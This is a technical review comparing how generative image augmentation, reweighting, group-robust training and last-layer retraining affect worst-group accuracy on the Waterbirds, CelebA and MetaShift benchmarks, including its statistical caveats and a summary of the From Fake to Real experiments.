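# Worst-group accuracy gains from generative augmentation compared with reweighting and group-robust training

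## Worst-group accuracy, the benchmarks and the two kinds of remedy

An image classifier can have high average accuracy but fail on rare combinations of object and setting, such as a waterbird on land, because the setting alone predicts the class in most training pictures. Researchers call this shortcut learning. They measure its effect by worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the combination, or group, that the classifier handles worst. One kind of remedy keeps the real images and changes their weights, the training objective or the last layer of the network. Another uses a generative model to add images of the rare combinations. It is hard to tell from published tables how much the generated images help, because the methods compared often use different information about the groups, and because the groups that determine the score are small.

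### Shortcut learning on Waterbirds

The standard test case is Waterbirds, which Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They made it by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto scenes of ocean, lake or forest. The task is to tell waterbirds, such as gulls, pelicans and mallards, from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear on water and 95% of the landbirds on land, so only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land.

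A classifier that used only the background would be right on 4,555 of those 4,795 images. Real networks also use the bird, but not enough. Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a common image network, starting from a version already trained on the ImageNet photo collection. Its test accuracy averaged 97.3% but was only 60.0% on its worst group.

The background in this example is the spurious attribute: a feature that goes with the class in the training data but does not determine it. A group is a combination of class and spurious attribute, so Waterbirds has four. The bias ratio is the share of training images in which class and attribute agree in the usual way, 95% for Waterbirds. Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimization (ERM), chooses the network weights θ that minimize the average loss

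$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(f_\theta(x_i),y_i),$$

where ℓ is a penalty for a wrong or unsure prediction on image x with class y. Groups do not enter the formula. The 56 waterbirds on land supply 1.2% of its terms, and a network can neglect them at little cost. Worst-group accuracy removes that cover:

$$\text{WGA}(f)=\min_{g}\;\frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}\mathbf{1}[f(x_i)=y_i].$$

The sum counts the correct predictions in group g, n_g is the number of test images in that group, and the minimum runs over all groups.

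Rare combinations make up a much larger share of the Waterbirds test set than of the training set, so Sagawa and colleagues compute average accuracy by weighting each group by its share of the training data, and later work follows them. The imaginary background-only classifier would score 95% on that average, 50% on a plain count of test images, and zero on its worst group.

### Three benchmarks

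*SAGE* (Luo, Zhao and Liu, 2026), which presents a generative method that doesn't use group labels, reports group counts for each split of the three usual benchmarks. The table gives these figures, except those for the MetaShift training images, which come from the version of the dataset used in *Discover and Cure* (Wu, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023).

| Benchmark | Group | Training | Validation | Test |
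|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | landbird on land | 3,498 | 467 | 2,255 |
| | landbird on water | 184 | 466 | 2,255 |
| | waterbird on land | 56 | 133 | 642 |
| | waterbird on water | 1,057 | 133 | 642 |
| CelebA | women with other hair | 71,629 | 8,535 | 9,767 |
| | men with other hair | 66,874 | 8,276 | 7,535 |
| | blond women | 22,880 | 2,874 | 2,480 |
| | blond men | 1,387 | 182 | 180 |
| MetaShift | cat with sofa | 231 | none | none |
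| | cat with bed | 380 | none | none |
| | dog with bench | 145 | none | none |
| | dog with bike | 367 | none | none |
| | cat with shelf | none | 34 | 201 |
| | dog with shelf | none | 47 | 259 |

The Waterbirds validation and test sets are deliberately split evenly between backgrounds. Sagawa and colleagues pasted the birds onto the backgrounds themselves, so they could make as many rare images as they needed for tuning and evaluation. They warn that a practitioner's validation set would normally be as skewed as the training set. At the training proportions, about 13 of the 266 validation waterbirds would be on land, instead of 133.

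CelebA is a collection of celebrity portraits, used here to classify hair as blond or not blond. The spurious attribute is the dataset's male or female annotation, and only the blond class is skewed. Men make up 6% of the blond training images and 48% of the rest, so a network learns to treat a man's face as evidence against blond hair. Only 15% of the 162,770 training images show blond people, so part of the failure on blond men is due to class imbalance. Blond men, the rare group, have 25 times as many training images as the rare group in Waterbirds, which gives a generator much more to learn from, but the test set has only 180 images of them.

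MetaShift is a less specific name, because it can refer to many tasks. Liang and Zou (2022), in *MetaShift*, sorted the photographs of Visual Genome, a collection with tags for the objects in each picture, into 12,868 sets by class and context, such as cats with sinks. Luo and colleagues use the task in the table, as do Yadav, Sharma and Yadav (2026), in *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning*. All its test animals appear with shelves, which no training group has, so the difficulty is a new context rather than a rare one. Worst-group accuracy is therefore the lower of two accuracies, one on 201 cats and one on 259 dogs.

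The training set for this version has 1,123 images in *Discover and Cure* and 1,024 in Luo and colleagues' work, and every group differs somewhat in size. Liang and Zou note that their sets can share images, since one photograph may show both a sofa and a bed. Removing duplicates may account for the gap. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), which compares 20 algorithms on 12 datasets, uses a different cat-and-dog task, with indoor and outdoor backgrounds and 2,276 training images. Results on the two tasks are not directly comparable. ERM scores 82.1% on the indoor/outdoor task and 64.2% in Luo and colleagues' runs on the shelf task.

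Published Waterbirds counts contain two discrepancies. In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) print the counts with the bird and background labels swapped. Yadav and colleagues list 1,018 waterbirds on water instead of 1,057.

### Remedies that keep the real images

Reweighting samples rare images more often, so that each group supplies an equal share of every training batch on average. On Waterbirds, each waterbird on land is then drawn about 62 times as often as each landbird on land. Subsampling reaches the same balance by discarding images until every group is as small as the smallest, which leaves 224 of the 4,795. Both methods take little compute, and Idrissi and colleagues found them competitive with more elaborate ones. However, neither adds new images. A network trained on reweighted data can still memorize the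 56 images of waterbirds on land, and subsampling loses most of the information about birds in general that the common groups contain.

Group distributionally robust optimization (Group DRO), which Sagawa and colleagues adapted from earlier work for large neural networks, changes the training objective. Reweighting fixes the weights by group size before training, whereas Group DRO continually shifts weight during training towards the group with the highest loss. A small but easy group therefore gets no more emphasis than it needs. Group DRO depends on strong regularization, which limits how closely the network can fit its training images. If the network fits them all perfectly, no group has any loss left, and changing the weights has no effect.

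Last-layer retraining changes only a network's final layer. In a network like ResNet-50, the earlier layers turn an image into a list of numbers, its features, and the final linear layer computes a weighted sum of those features as a score for each class. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested what the features contain. Their ERM network had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8% on Waterbirds test images and 93.7% on birds against plain grey. The network had learned the birds nearly as well as one trained without the misleading backgrounds, and they concluded that the fault lay mainly in how the last layer weighted the features. Their remedy, deep feature reweighting (DFR), freezes the features and refits only the last layer on a small set of real images balanced across groups, usually taken from the validation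 data. For Waterbirds, the set has 532 images, 133 from each of four groups.

### Generative augmentation

Generative augmentation changes the images. A model trained on a large outside collection generates new images of the rare group, or edits images from common groups into images of the rare one. These images can be added to the main training set, an earlier round of pretraining, or the balanced set for the last layer. Before diffusion models became dominant, researchers used generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which an image generator is trained against a second network that is trained to distinguish its output from real photographs. *Model Patching* (Goel et al., 2020), for example, used GANs to translate images from one group of a class into another.

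Luo and colleagues argue that repeating the same real examples reduces diversity and encourages overfitting, whereas a generator can add new images of waterbirds on land to the 56 real ones. But a generated image may show the wrong bird or contain artifacts that the classifier learns to use as a new shortcut. The generator has also learned about birds and lakes from millions of images outside the benchmark, so a gain over reweighting may come from extra data as much as from better balance.

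The two approaches are easy to combine. Luo and colleagues train on generated images and then refit the last layer, while Yadav and colleagues follow their generation step with Group DRO. To measure how much the generated images contribute to a combined system's score, one must also test the same system without them.

Most of the generators are text-to-image diffusion models. To train one, engineers add random noise to a picture and adjust a network until it can predict that noise from the noisy picture and a caption. Generation starts from pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at each step, while the caption, or prompt, steers the result. Stable Diffusion 1.5, which Luo and colleagues use, works on a compressed form of the picture, and a decoder turns the final result into pixels. They generate each 512 by 512 pixel image in 50 steps.

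A general-purpose model prompted with "a photo of a waterbird" produces pictures that may not look like the benchmark's. Fine-tuning continues the model's training on benchmark images to close that gap. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) reduces the computation needed by freezing the original weights and training only some small added matrices. One can also add an invented word to the model's vocabulary and learn the vector that represents it. The word then prompts the model to produce images like a particular cluster of training images, even if nobody has described what they have in common. However, a generator fine-tuned on waterbirds on land still has only the same 56 examples to learn from.

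Inpainting regenerates only a masked region of an image, which the model fills to match the prompt and the surrounding pixels. Yadav and colleagues locate the bird with automatic detection and segmentation tools, mask everything else, and fill in an ocean, a lake, mountains or a forest. One image of a landbird on land yields four versions of the same bird. Inpainting can also replace the bird and keep the scene, which can turn a landbird on land into a waterbird on land. Either way, the new image's labels come from the intended edit and not from a human annotator, so a failed edit produces a mislabelled image.

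### Three uses of group labels

Group labels annotate the spurious attribute, and methods can use them at three points. Group reweighting, group subsampling and Group DRO use them in training and need the background labelled in every training image. A generator that makes images group by group also needs them in training. DFR needs them only to retrain the last layer, on a few hundred images. The third point is model selection, the choice of hyperparameters and stopping point on validation data. Kirichenko and colleagues observe that virtually all methods in this literature use group labels for model selection, including methods that train without them.

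Worst-group accuracy depends heavily on how models are selected. When Idrissi and colleagues chose models by average validation accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy, the worst-group test accuracy of their seven methods fell by between 10 and 24 points, averaged over two image and two text datasets. Yang and colleagues found that selecting by worst-class accuracy, which requires no group labels, lowered worst-group accuracy by less than 2 points compared with selecting on group labels, on average over their methods and datasets. The gap was larger on CelebA, where selection by worst-class accuracy fell 5.0 points short of the best choice available and selection by overall accuracy fell 18.6 points short.

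The validation labels are even more useful on Waterbirds than this suggests, because the validation set contains 133 real waterbirds on land and the training set only 56. DFR fits its last layer to validation images, so in total it trains on more than three times as many real examples of the rare group as a method that uses those images only for tuning. A generator fine-tuned only on the training set is therefore at a disadvantage against DFR. Label counts also don't measure the knowledge needed to write a prompt such as "a waterbird in a forest", which requires no annotation of individual images but does require somebody to know that the background is the problem.

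### How small a difference the test sets can show

Even with labels and tuning equal, a difference of a point or two may mean nothing. A group's test accuracy is a proportion p out of n images, and a different draw of n images of the same kind would have given a somewhat different figure. The standard error of that figure is

$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

At scores typical of good methods, the smallest test groups give these values, in percentage points:

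| Test group | Images | Accuracy | Standard error | Value of one image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on land | 642 | 93% | 1.0 | 0.16 |
| Blond men | 180 | 88% | 2.4 | 0.56 |
| Cats on shelves | 201 | 80% | 2.8 | 0.50 |

A 95% interval extends about two standard errors each way, so a measured accuracy of 88% on blond men is compatible with a true accuracy of roughly 83% to 93%. In their main comparison, Sagawa and colleagues report Group DRO's accuracy as 91.4% on Waterbirds, with a standard error of 1.1 points, and 88.9% on CelebA, with a standard error of 2.3 points. These errors match what the formula gives for 642 and 180 images. When the worst group is landbirds on water, which has 2,255 test images, the standard error is only about half a point. Taking the lowest of several noisy figures also lowers the score slightly when the groups' accuracies are close together.

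Later papers mostly report the spread over training runs with different random seeds instead. Luo and colleagues give 89.5% on Waterbirds with a standard deviation of 0.1 over three runs. A tenth of a point is less than one bird in the 642 test images of waterbirds on land, while the sampling error at that accuracy is 1.2 points. The small spread is real, but it measures only how much the result varies between training runs. Idrissi and colleagues say that their error bars cover data shuffling, subsampling and the initialization of the last layer. Every run uses the same test images, so if these happen to include a dozen unusually hard birds, all the runs will tend to miss them, and the average will drop without any change in the spread. Reducing this error requires more test images, not more seeds. Leaving out the sampling error matters to anyone who wants to know whether a method is better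 on waterbirds on land in general, and not just on these 642 images.

If two methods were tested on independent sets of images, the standard error of the difference between them would be about 1.4 points on Waterbirds, 3.4 on CelebA and 4.0 on MetaShift. But competing methods are tested on the same images and tend to fail on the same hard ones, which a paired comparison takes into account. If method A alone is right on b of the n images and method B alone on c, the images on which they agree cancel out, and B's lead is (c − b)/n, with a standard error of about √(b + c)/n. For example, if A classifies 158 of the 180 blond men correctly and B 162, B leads by 2.2 points. If A alone is right on 4 and B alone on 8, the standard error is 1.9 points, compared with 3.3 from the unpaired formula. This calculation requires each method's prediction on each test image. With only the two accuracies, the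 standard error could be anywhere between 1.1 and 3.5 points.

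## How strong reweighting, group-robust training and last-layer retraining are when tuned

With group labels and careful tuning, methods that add no images usually reach 86% to 93% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and 84% to 92% on CelebA. To show that generated images are needed, results with them have to exceed those figures, not just the 60% that an ordinary network reaches. Published scores make this comparison harder because they can differ by more than ten points between papers for the same method.

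### Fixed weights and moving weights

Reweighting multiplies the loss on each image by a weight that depends on the image's group. If there are m groups, and group g has n_g of the n training images, the weight that balances the groups is

$$w_g=\frac{n}{m\,n_g}.$$

The training loss then becomes the plain average of the groups' mean losses, L_g:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_{g_i}\,\ell(f_\theta(x_i),y_i)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{g=1}^{m}L_g(\theta).$$

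On Waterbirds, the weights are about 21.4 for a waterbird on land, 6.5 for a landbird on water, 1.1 for a waterbird on water and 0.34 for a landbird on land. Sampling images with probability proportional to these weights, as Idrissi and colleagues do, gives the same loss on average.

Group DRO minimizes the highest group loss instead of the average:

$$\min_\theta\,\max_g\,L_g(\theta)=\min_\theta\,\max_q\,\sum_{g=1}^{m}q_g L_g(\theta),$$

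where the weights q_g are non-negative and add up to 1. The two sides are equal because the largest possible weighted average of several numbers puts all the weight on the largest of them. ERM and reweighting minimize the same sum with fixed weights. Under ERM a group's weight is its share of the training set, which is 0.012 for waterbirds on land, and under reweighting every group on Waterbirds gets 0.25.

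If all the weight went to the worst group at every step, training would lurch from one group to another. The Group DRO algorithm therefore moves the weights gradually. At each step it measures the group losses on a batch of images, updates the weights by

$$q_g\leftarrow\frac{q_g\,e^{\eta L_g}}{\sum_{h}q_h\,e^{\eta L_h}},$$

and then adjusts the network to reduce the weighted sum. The constant η sets the speed. Suppose that one group's loss stays at 1.0 and another's at 0.2. With η = 0.1, the value that Idrissi and colleagues used, the ratio between the two weights doubles about every 9 steps. With η = 0.01 it takes about 87.

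Equal training losses do not guarantee equal test accuracy. In 2019, Sagawa and colleagues trained several Group DRO models on Waterbirds. In one of them, accuracy was 15.4 points lower on test images than on training images for the smallest group, waterbirds on land, and 1.0 point lower for the largest, landbirds on land. They therefore proposed adding C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the number of training images in the group and C is another hyperparameter to tune. The added term is about eight times as large for the smallest group as for the largest, so training has to push the smallest group's loss below the others.

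### Why reweighting can fail in a network that fits every image

In the 2019 experiments on CelebA, ERM and Group DRO both fitted nearly every training image at the default settings and scored 41.1% on the worst test group. Sagawa and colleagues then raised the L2 penalty on large weights to 1,000 times its default. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy rose to 86.7%, while ERM's fell to 37.8%.

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, analysed the problem for reweighting, using logistic regression, which is also what a network's last layer computes from its features. Write the two classes as y = 1 and y = −1. The margin of an image is y(θ·x), which is positive if the model classifies the image correctly. When the margin is large, the logistic loss is close to e^(−margin), and a group weight turns it into

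$$w_g\,e^{-\text{margin}}=e^{-(\text{margin}-\ln w_g)}.$$

A weight thus has the same effect as subtracting a constant from the margin. The constants for a waterbird on land and a landbird on land differ by ln 62, or about 4.1. If the model has enough features to classify every training image correctly, training can keep reducing the loss by scaling up θ, and all the margins grow in proportion. Once the margins are in the hundreds, a difference of 4.1 hardly matters. The model approaches the same boundary as it would without weights, the one farthest from the nearest training images.

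That boundary may still rely on the background. In the 2020 analysis, each image has a core feature (the bird), a spurious feature (the background) and many noise features unique to it. A model can memorize an image by putting weight on its noise features, but this makes θ longer, and the maximum-margin solution is the shortest θ that fits every image with a fixed margin. So the model relies more on whichever feature leaves fewer images to memorize. In Waterbirds, the background is misleading in 240 of the 4,795 training images. If the bird were hard to recognize in 10% of the training images, a model that relied on the bird would have to memorize about 480 images, twice as many as one that relied on the background. The proof involves constants that this count ignores, but the comparison is the same. The amount of memorization grows with the size of the rare groups if the model relies on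 the background, but with the size of the whole dataset if it relies on the object.

Subsampling changes the number of images a model must memorize when it relies on a given cue, whereas reweighting does not. In a balanced set of 224 images, a model that relies on the background must memorize the 112 images where the background misleads, compared with about 22 if it relies on a bird cue that fails on 10% of images.

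The formal theorem covers only extreme cases, in which the common groups make up at least 2,000 of every 2,001 images. For ordinary benchmarks the evidence is experimental. Sagawa and colleagues trained ResNet-10 networks of increasing width on CelebA with a reweighted loss. The narrowest network misclassified 12.4% of its worst training group and reached a worst-group test accuracy of 74.4%. Networks wide enough to fit every training image had worst-group test accuracies below 40%, although their average accuracy was better. A wide network trained on a subsample of 3.4% of the images reached 84.9% on the worst group. Its average accuracy was 88.9%, compared with 88.7% for the narrow reweighted network.

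The settings Idrissi and colleagues found in their search fit this account. Their best group-reweighted model on Waterbirds stopped training after 3 epochs (passes through the data) and used an L2 penalty of 1, while their best subsampled model trained for 175 epochs with a penalty of 0.01. With only a weak penalty and no early stopping, average worst-group accuracy over their four datasets fell by 12.0 points for group reweighting and 10.3 for Group DRO, but by only 1.5 for subsampling.

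They also point out that reweighting with early stopping is a partial form of subsampling. Three epochs of balanced sampling on Waterbirds use each image of a waterbird on land about 64 times but leave out roughly a third of the images of landbirds on land.

The memorization argument gives one reason to expect generated images to help. Each generated waterbird on land is another image that a model relying on the background would have to memorize, whereas giving an existing image more weight adds nothing to memorize. Subsampling also makes the background a less useful cue and needs no generator, but it discards 95% of the real birds. Generation could balance the groups while keeping them.

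### Deep feature reweighting step by step

DFR avoids most of these difficulties by leaving the features as they are. Kirichenko and colleagues' procedure runs as follows:

1. Train a network with ERM on the full training set, then freeze it.
2. Pass the held-out images through the network and record their features, which for a ResNet-50 are 2,048 numbers per image. Put all the features on the same scale.
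3. Draw a random subset of the held-out images in which every group is as large as the smallest.
4. Fit a new last layer to that subset by logistic regression with an L1 penalty.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with fresh subsets, and average the weights of the fitted layers.

For a subset B, with z_i the features of image i, step 4 finds the weights v and the offset b that minimize

$$\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{i\in B}\ln\!\left(1+e^{-y_i(v\cdot z_i+b)}\right)+\lambda\sum_j|v_j|.$$

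The second term is the L1 penalty, which sets many of the weights to exactly zero, so the new layer does not use most of the features. The layer has 2,049 parameters and the balanced Waterbirds subset has 532 images, so without a penalty the layer could fit all of them perfectly, possibly using features of the background. One chooses λ by fitting the layer on part of the held-out data and measuring worst-group accuracy on the rest.

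Repeated draws use more of the examples from the common groups. Each subset of the Waterbirds validation data contains all 266 waterbirds but only about 28% of the landbirds. Averaging the fits from several subsets lets most of the landbirds contribute while each fit stays balanced.

### Simple balancing against Group DRO

Idrissi and colleagues tried 50 random hyperparameter combinations for each method on each dataset and ran every combination five times. Joshi, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges and Opportunities in Improving Worst-Group Generalization in Presence of Spurious Features*, tried 16 combinations for each of eight methods and an ERM baseline, then reran the best three with three seeds each. Both teams chose settings by worst-group validation accuracy, and on Waterbirds and CelebA both used ResNet-50 networks pretrained on ImageNet. The table gives their worst-group test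 accuracies.

| Method | Waterbirds, Idrissi | Waterbirds, Joshi | CelebA, Idrissi | CelebA, Joshi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 85.5 | 80.1 | 79.7 | 78.7 |
| Reweighting by class only | 86.1 | not run | 82.9 | not run |
| Group reweighting | 87.6 | 88.1 | 84.3 | 88.6 |
| Group subsampling | 89.1 | not run | 85.6 | not run |
| Group DRO | 87.1 | 85.7 | 86.9 | 89.4 |
| DFR | not run | 90.6 | not run | 89.1 |

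Idrissi and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between group reweighting, subsampling and Group DRO on either image dataset. Group DRO did clearly better only on a text dataset, MultiNLI, where the spurious attribute affects a small part of the data. Subsampling was the quickest, at a median of 5 minutes per epoch compared with 39 for Group DRO. Joshi and colleagues write that simple balancing beat Group DRO on all five of their datasets, but Group DRO is slightly ahead in their own CelebA figures. On Waterbirds, balancing led by 2.4 points, which is more than the spread between their runs but only about 15 test images if the worst group is waterbirds on land.

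Tuning mattered more than the choice between these methods. On every dataset Joshi and colleagues tried, the worst settings within the recommended ranges gave at most 30% of the worst-group accuracy of the best settings, averaged over methods.

The loss Idrissi and colleagues found when selecting models by average accuracy is large enough to reverse a ranking. Group DRO averaged 80.5% over the four datasets with group-labelled selection and 65.6% without it. ERM with group-labelled selection averaged 73.5%, so a network trained without group labels could beat one trained with them. If a paper compares an augmented network selected with group labels against an ERM network selected without them, part of the gap comes from model selection rather than the images.

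### Which failures the last layer can repair

Yang and colleagues ran a broader benchmark of 20 algorithms on 12 datasets. The algorithms include ERM, group-robust methods, methods for class imbalance and the mixing-based augmentation Mixup, and the datasets include clinical notes and chest X-rays. For each combination of algorithm and dataset, the researchers tried 16 random hyperparameter settings and reran the best with three seeds, training more than 10,000 networks in total.

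They also balanced the training of each network's features and final classifier separately. On datasets where spurious correlation is the main problem, balancing the classifier raised worst-group accuracy by 8.1 points over ERM, while balancing the features lowered it by 0.3. This supports Kirichenko and colleagues' view that ERM learns adequate features of the object but misuses them. But where some attributes were rare in training and did not predict the class, only balancing the features helped, by 1.1 points. Where the test attributes did not occur in training at all, neither change helped. Tasks like MetaShift's cats and dogs with shelves are of this last kind, so methods that only rebalance the data are a weaker baseline for a generator there.

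The benchmark's main results use no group labels in training or validation, so group-based methods balance the classes instead. In this setting, DFR scored 89.0% on Waterbirds, compared with 73.1% for Group DRO and 69.1% for ERM. DFR's score is weak evidence of robustness without labels, because it probably depends on the evenly split Waterbirds validation set, where any class-balanced subset is also nearly balanced by group. CelebA's validation set lacks this balance, and DFR scored 73.7% there. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*, quote the benchmark's results with group labels, where DFR reaches 91.0% on Waterbirds and 90.4% on CelebA. Group labels therefore improved DFR's score by 2 points on Waterbirds and nearly 17 on CelebA.

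Raising worst-group accuracy can also increase errors that the score does not reflect. Yang and colleagues found that higher worst-group accuracy came with lower worst-case precision. Precision is the share of a model's predictions of a class that are correct, and worst-case precision is the precision of the class where it is lowest. A network that labels more people blond will correctly identify more blond men but also mislabel more people with other hair colors. In medical diagnosis, the corresponding errors are false alarms.

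### Retraining with few or no group labels

Several methods replace DFR's group labels with information from the ERM network. SELF (LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar, 2023) compares the finished network with an earlier checkpoint, picks the held-out images on which their outputs differ most, and fine-tunes the last layer on those images. Networks tend to learn an easy shortcut early, so a large change in output can indicate an image on which the shortcut misleads. SELF still needs group labels to choose its settings.

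Ghaznavi, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation*, dropped that requirement as well. Their method, EVaLS, randomly splits the validation data into two parts. It ranks the images of each class in the first part by the ERM network's loss, then refits the last layer on the k images with the highest loss and the k with the lowest. High-loss images come disproportionately from rare groups and low-loss images from common ones, so the selected images are more evenly balanced across groups than the data they came from. The researchers prove that suitable cut-offs exist if the network's scores for the common and rare images of a class follow two bell curves, and the curve for the rare images is either wider than the other or far enough from it.

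EVaLS uses the second part of the data to choose k. An existing algorithm, EIIL, uses the ERM network's predictions to divide the images of each class into two "environments" that differ in their mix of groups. On datasets with spurious correlations, the share of the rare group differed between the two environments by 28.7 points on average. EVaLS keeps the k that gives the highest accuracy in the worst environment.

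Ghaznavi and colleagues report these worst-group accuracies:

| Method | Use of group labels | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | training and selection | 91.4 | 88.9 |
| DFR | last layer and selection | 92.9 | 88.3 |
| SELF | selection | 91.6 | 83.9 |
| EVaLS with labelled selection | selection | 89.4 | 84.6 |
| EVaLS | none | 88.4 | 85.3 |
| ERM | none | 66.4 | 47.4 |

EVaLS recovers most of the gap between ERM and DFR without group labels. On Waterbirds, however, it benefits from the same evenly split validation set as DFR does in Yang and colleagues' benchmark, where balancing by class alone reached 89.0%. Its standard deviation over three runs is also large, at 3.1 points. The CelebA result is stronger evidence because class balancing helped much less there and the standard deviation is only 0.4 points. A generative method that works without group labels should therefore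 beat about 85% on CelebA, since ERM alone is a baseline nearly 40 points too low.

Label-free methods also have an advantage when the data contain an unlabelled shortcut. Ghaznavi and colleagues tested this on composite pictures with a photograph above and a red or green image of a digit or a piece of clothing below. Both the colour and the type of the lower image correlated with the class, but they gave DFR labels only for the type. When colour agreed with the class in 95% of cases, DFR's worst-group accuracy was about 35 points lower than with labels for both attributes. EVaLS, which used no labels for either attribute, did better than DFR with type labels alone.

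### Why gains over ERM are not comparable across papers

SCER, a 2025 method from Park and colleagues, shows how much a reported gain depends on the baseline. It adds a term to the Group DRO loss that penalizes last-layer weights aligned with a "spurious" direction in feature space and rewards weights aligned with a "core" direction. SCER computes both directions from each group's mean feature vector during training. The spurious direction comes from differences between backgrounds within a class, and the core direction comes from differences between classes on the same background. SCER uses group labels in training and in model selection, and scored 91.2% on Waterbirds, 91.4% on CelebA and 86.7% on the indoor/outdoor version of MetaShift.

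On Waterbirds, SCER's score of 91.2% is 12.6 points above the Group DRO score in the same table, 78.6%, which comes from Yang and colleagues' benchmark. DFR scored 91.0% in that table, only 0.2 points below SCER. Park and colleagues also ran SCER in the set-up of an earlier paper that had stopped Group DRO early. There SCER scored 91.7% and Group DRO 90.7%. The lead shrank to 1.0 point, about six of the 642 waterbirds on land, because the Group DRO baseline was better.

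ERM varies even more than Group DRO. The next table shows what Group DRO appears to gain over it in eight settings.

| Setting | Waterbirds: ERM | Group DRO | Gain | CelebA: ERM | Group DRO | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sagawa (2019), default penalty | 60.0 | 76.9 | 16.9 | 41.1 | 41.1 | 0.0 |
| Sagawa (2019), strong penalty | 21.3 | 84.6 | 63.3 | 37.8 | 86.7 | 48.9 |
| Sagawa (2019), early stopping | 6.7 | 86.0 | 79.3 | 25.0 | 88.3 | 63.3 |
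| Idrissi | 85.5 | 87.1 | 1.6 | 79.7 | 86.9 | 7.2 |
| Yang, no group labels | 69.1 | 73.1 | 4.0 | 57.6 | 68.3 | 10.7 |
| Yang, group labels | 69.1 | 78.6 | 9.5 | 62.6 | 89.0 | 26.4 |
| Joshi | 80.1 | 85.7 | 5.6 | 78.7 | 89.4 | 10.7 |
| Ghaznavi | 66.4 | 91.4 | 25.0 | 47.4 | 88.9 | 41.5 |

Group DRO's gain over ERM on Waterbirds ranges from 1.6 to 79.3 points, but its own scores in those two rows differ by only 1.1 points, so nearly all the difference comes from ERM. Strong regularization improves Group DRO's worst-group accuracy but sharply lowers ERM's, because a network that cannot fit every image fails on the rare ones first. A long search with group-labelled validation data raises ERM's score. Idrissi and colleagues' best ERM run on Waterbirds used batches of 4 images and trained for about 257 epochs. Test scores for their five best ERM settings ranged from 79.4% to 85.6%, compared with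 87.9% to 89.1% for subsampling.

A paper whose new method scored 90% on Waterbirds could thus correctly report a gain of 30 points over the default ERM network of 2019, or 4.5 points over the tuned one of 2021. A method with a reported gain of 10 points might therefore be as good as one with a gain of 25, or better, if its baseline was better tuned.

Comparing final scores is safer than comparing gains, but it also mixes rerun results with results quoted from other papers. Ghaznavi and colleagues, for example, take their Waterbirds and CelebA scores for Group DRO and DFR from an earlier paper. Even methods with nearly the same objective can score very differently within one benchmark. In Yang and colleagues' results with group labels, multiplying the losses by group weights gave 86.9% on Waterbirds, while drawing images in the same proportions gave 77.7%. Both methods aim at the same average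 loss, so the 9-point gap must come from the settings and the course of training.

DFR gives the most consistent results. With group labels, it scores 90.6%, 91.0% and 92.9% on Waterbirds in the three comparisons above, and 88.3% to 90.4% on CelebA.

Baseline classifiers can also benefit from outside data through pretraining. Yang and colleagues found that worst-group accuracy consistently improved when they replaced the usual ImageNet pretraining data with a larger version of ImageNet, and again when they used a still larger dataset. Researchers who credit a generator with the whole improvement should therefore compare it with a classifier whose pretraining was about as broad as the generator's.

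## Pretraining on balanced synthetic images: the From Fake to Real experiments

In *From Fake to Real*, Qraitem, Saenko and Plummer (2024) pretrained classifiers on a balanced set of synthetic images, then trained them on the real, skewed ones. They compared this with two older schemes that mix synthetic and real images in one training set, and combined all three with resampling, Group DRO and DFR. The value of the synthetic images depended heavily on the bias ratio. At 95%, the ratio in Waterbirds, the images added almost nothing to Group DRO or DFR, but at 99.9%, pretraining on them added 20 points or more to both.

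### Three ways to use the same images

Equal-size balancing adds synthetic images to the smaller groups until every group is as large as the largest. Additive balancing adds the same number of synthetic images to every group. From Fake to Real (FFR) also uses a balanced synthetic set, but first trains the network on that set alone. It then fine-tunes the network on only the real images, with ERM or a robust method.

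Qraitem and colleagues gave all three schemes the same number of synthetic images, namely the number that equal-size balancing needs. They did not use Waterbirds itself, but its counts make the differences easy to see:

| Group | Real images | Synthetic, equal-size balancing | Synthetic, additive balancing or FFR |
|---|---|---|---|
| landbird on land | 3,498 | 0 | 2,299 |
| landbird on water | 184 | 3,314 | 2,299 |
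| waterbird on land | 56 | 3,442 | 2,299 |
| waterbird on water | 1,057 | 2,441 | 2,299 |

With equal-size balancing, waterbirds appear in half of all land images and half of all water images, so the background by itself no longer predicts the bird. But the background combined with whether the image is real or synthetic does help predict it. On land, 98.4% of the waterbirds are synthetic, and every synthetic image shows a waterbird, compared with 1.6% of the real images. On water, waterbirds make up 42% of the synthetic images and 85% of the real ones.

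Suppose a network recognizes the background and can tell whether an image is synthetic, but ignores the bird. On real images, it could answer "waterbird" for water and "landbird" for land, and on synthetic images it could do the opposite. It would be right on 11,311 of the 13,992 training images (81%), compared with 50% if it used only the background. Because the test images are all real, it would label every test bird by its background, and its worst-group accuracy would be zero.

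Additive balancing does not create this reversed pattern, because its synthetic images are evenly split. But it also weakens the original pattern less, because the real images keep their skew. A network that used only the background would still be right on 65% of the combined set.

### The theorem and its assumption

Qraitem and colleagues prove that no amount of added synthetic data can remove the problem completely. Let Y be the class, B the spurious attribute and G the source of an image, real or synthetic. If the class depends on the attribute in the original dataset D, so that P_D(Y | B) ≠ P_D(Y), then for every dataset D̄ made by adding synthetic images to D,

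$$P_{\bar D}(Y\mid B,G)\neq P_{\bar D}(Y).$$

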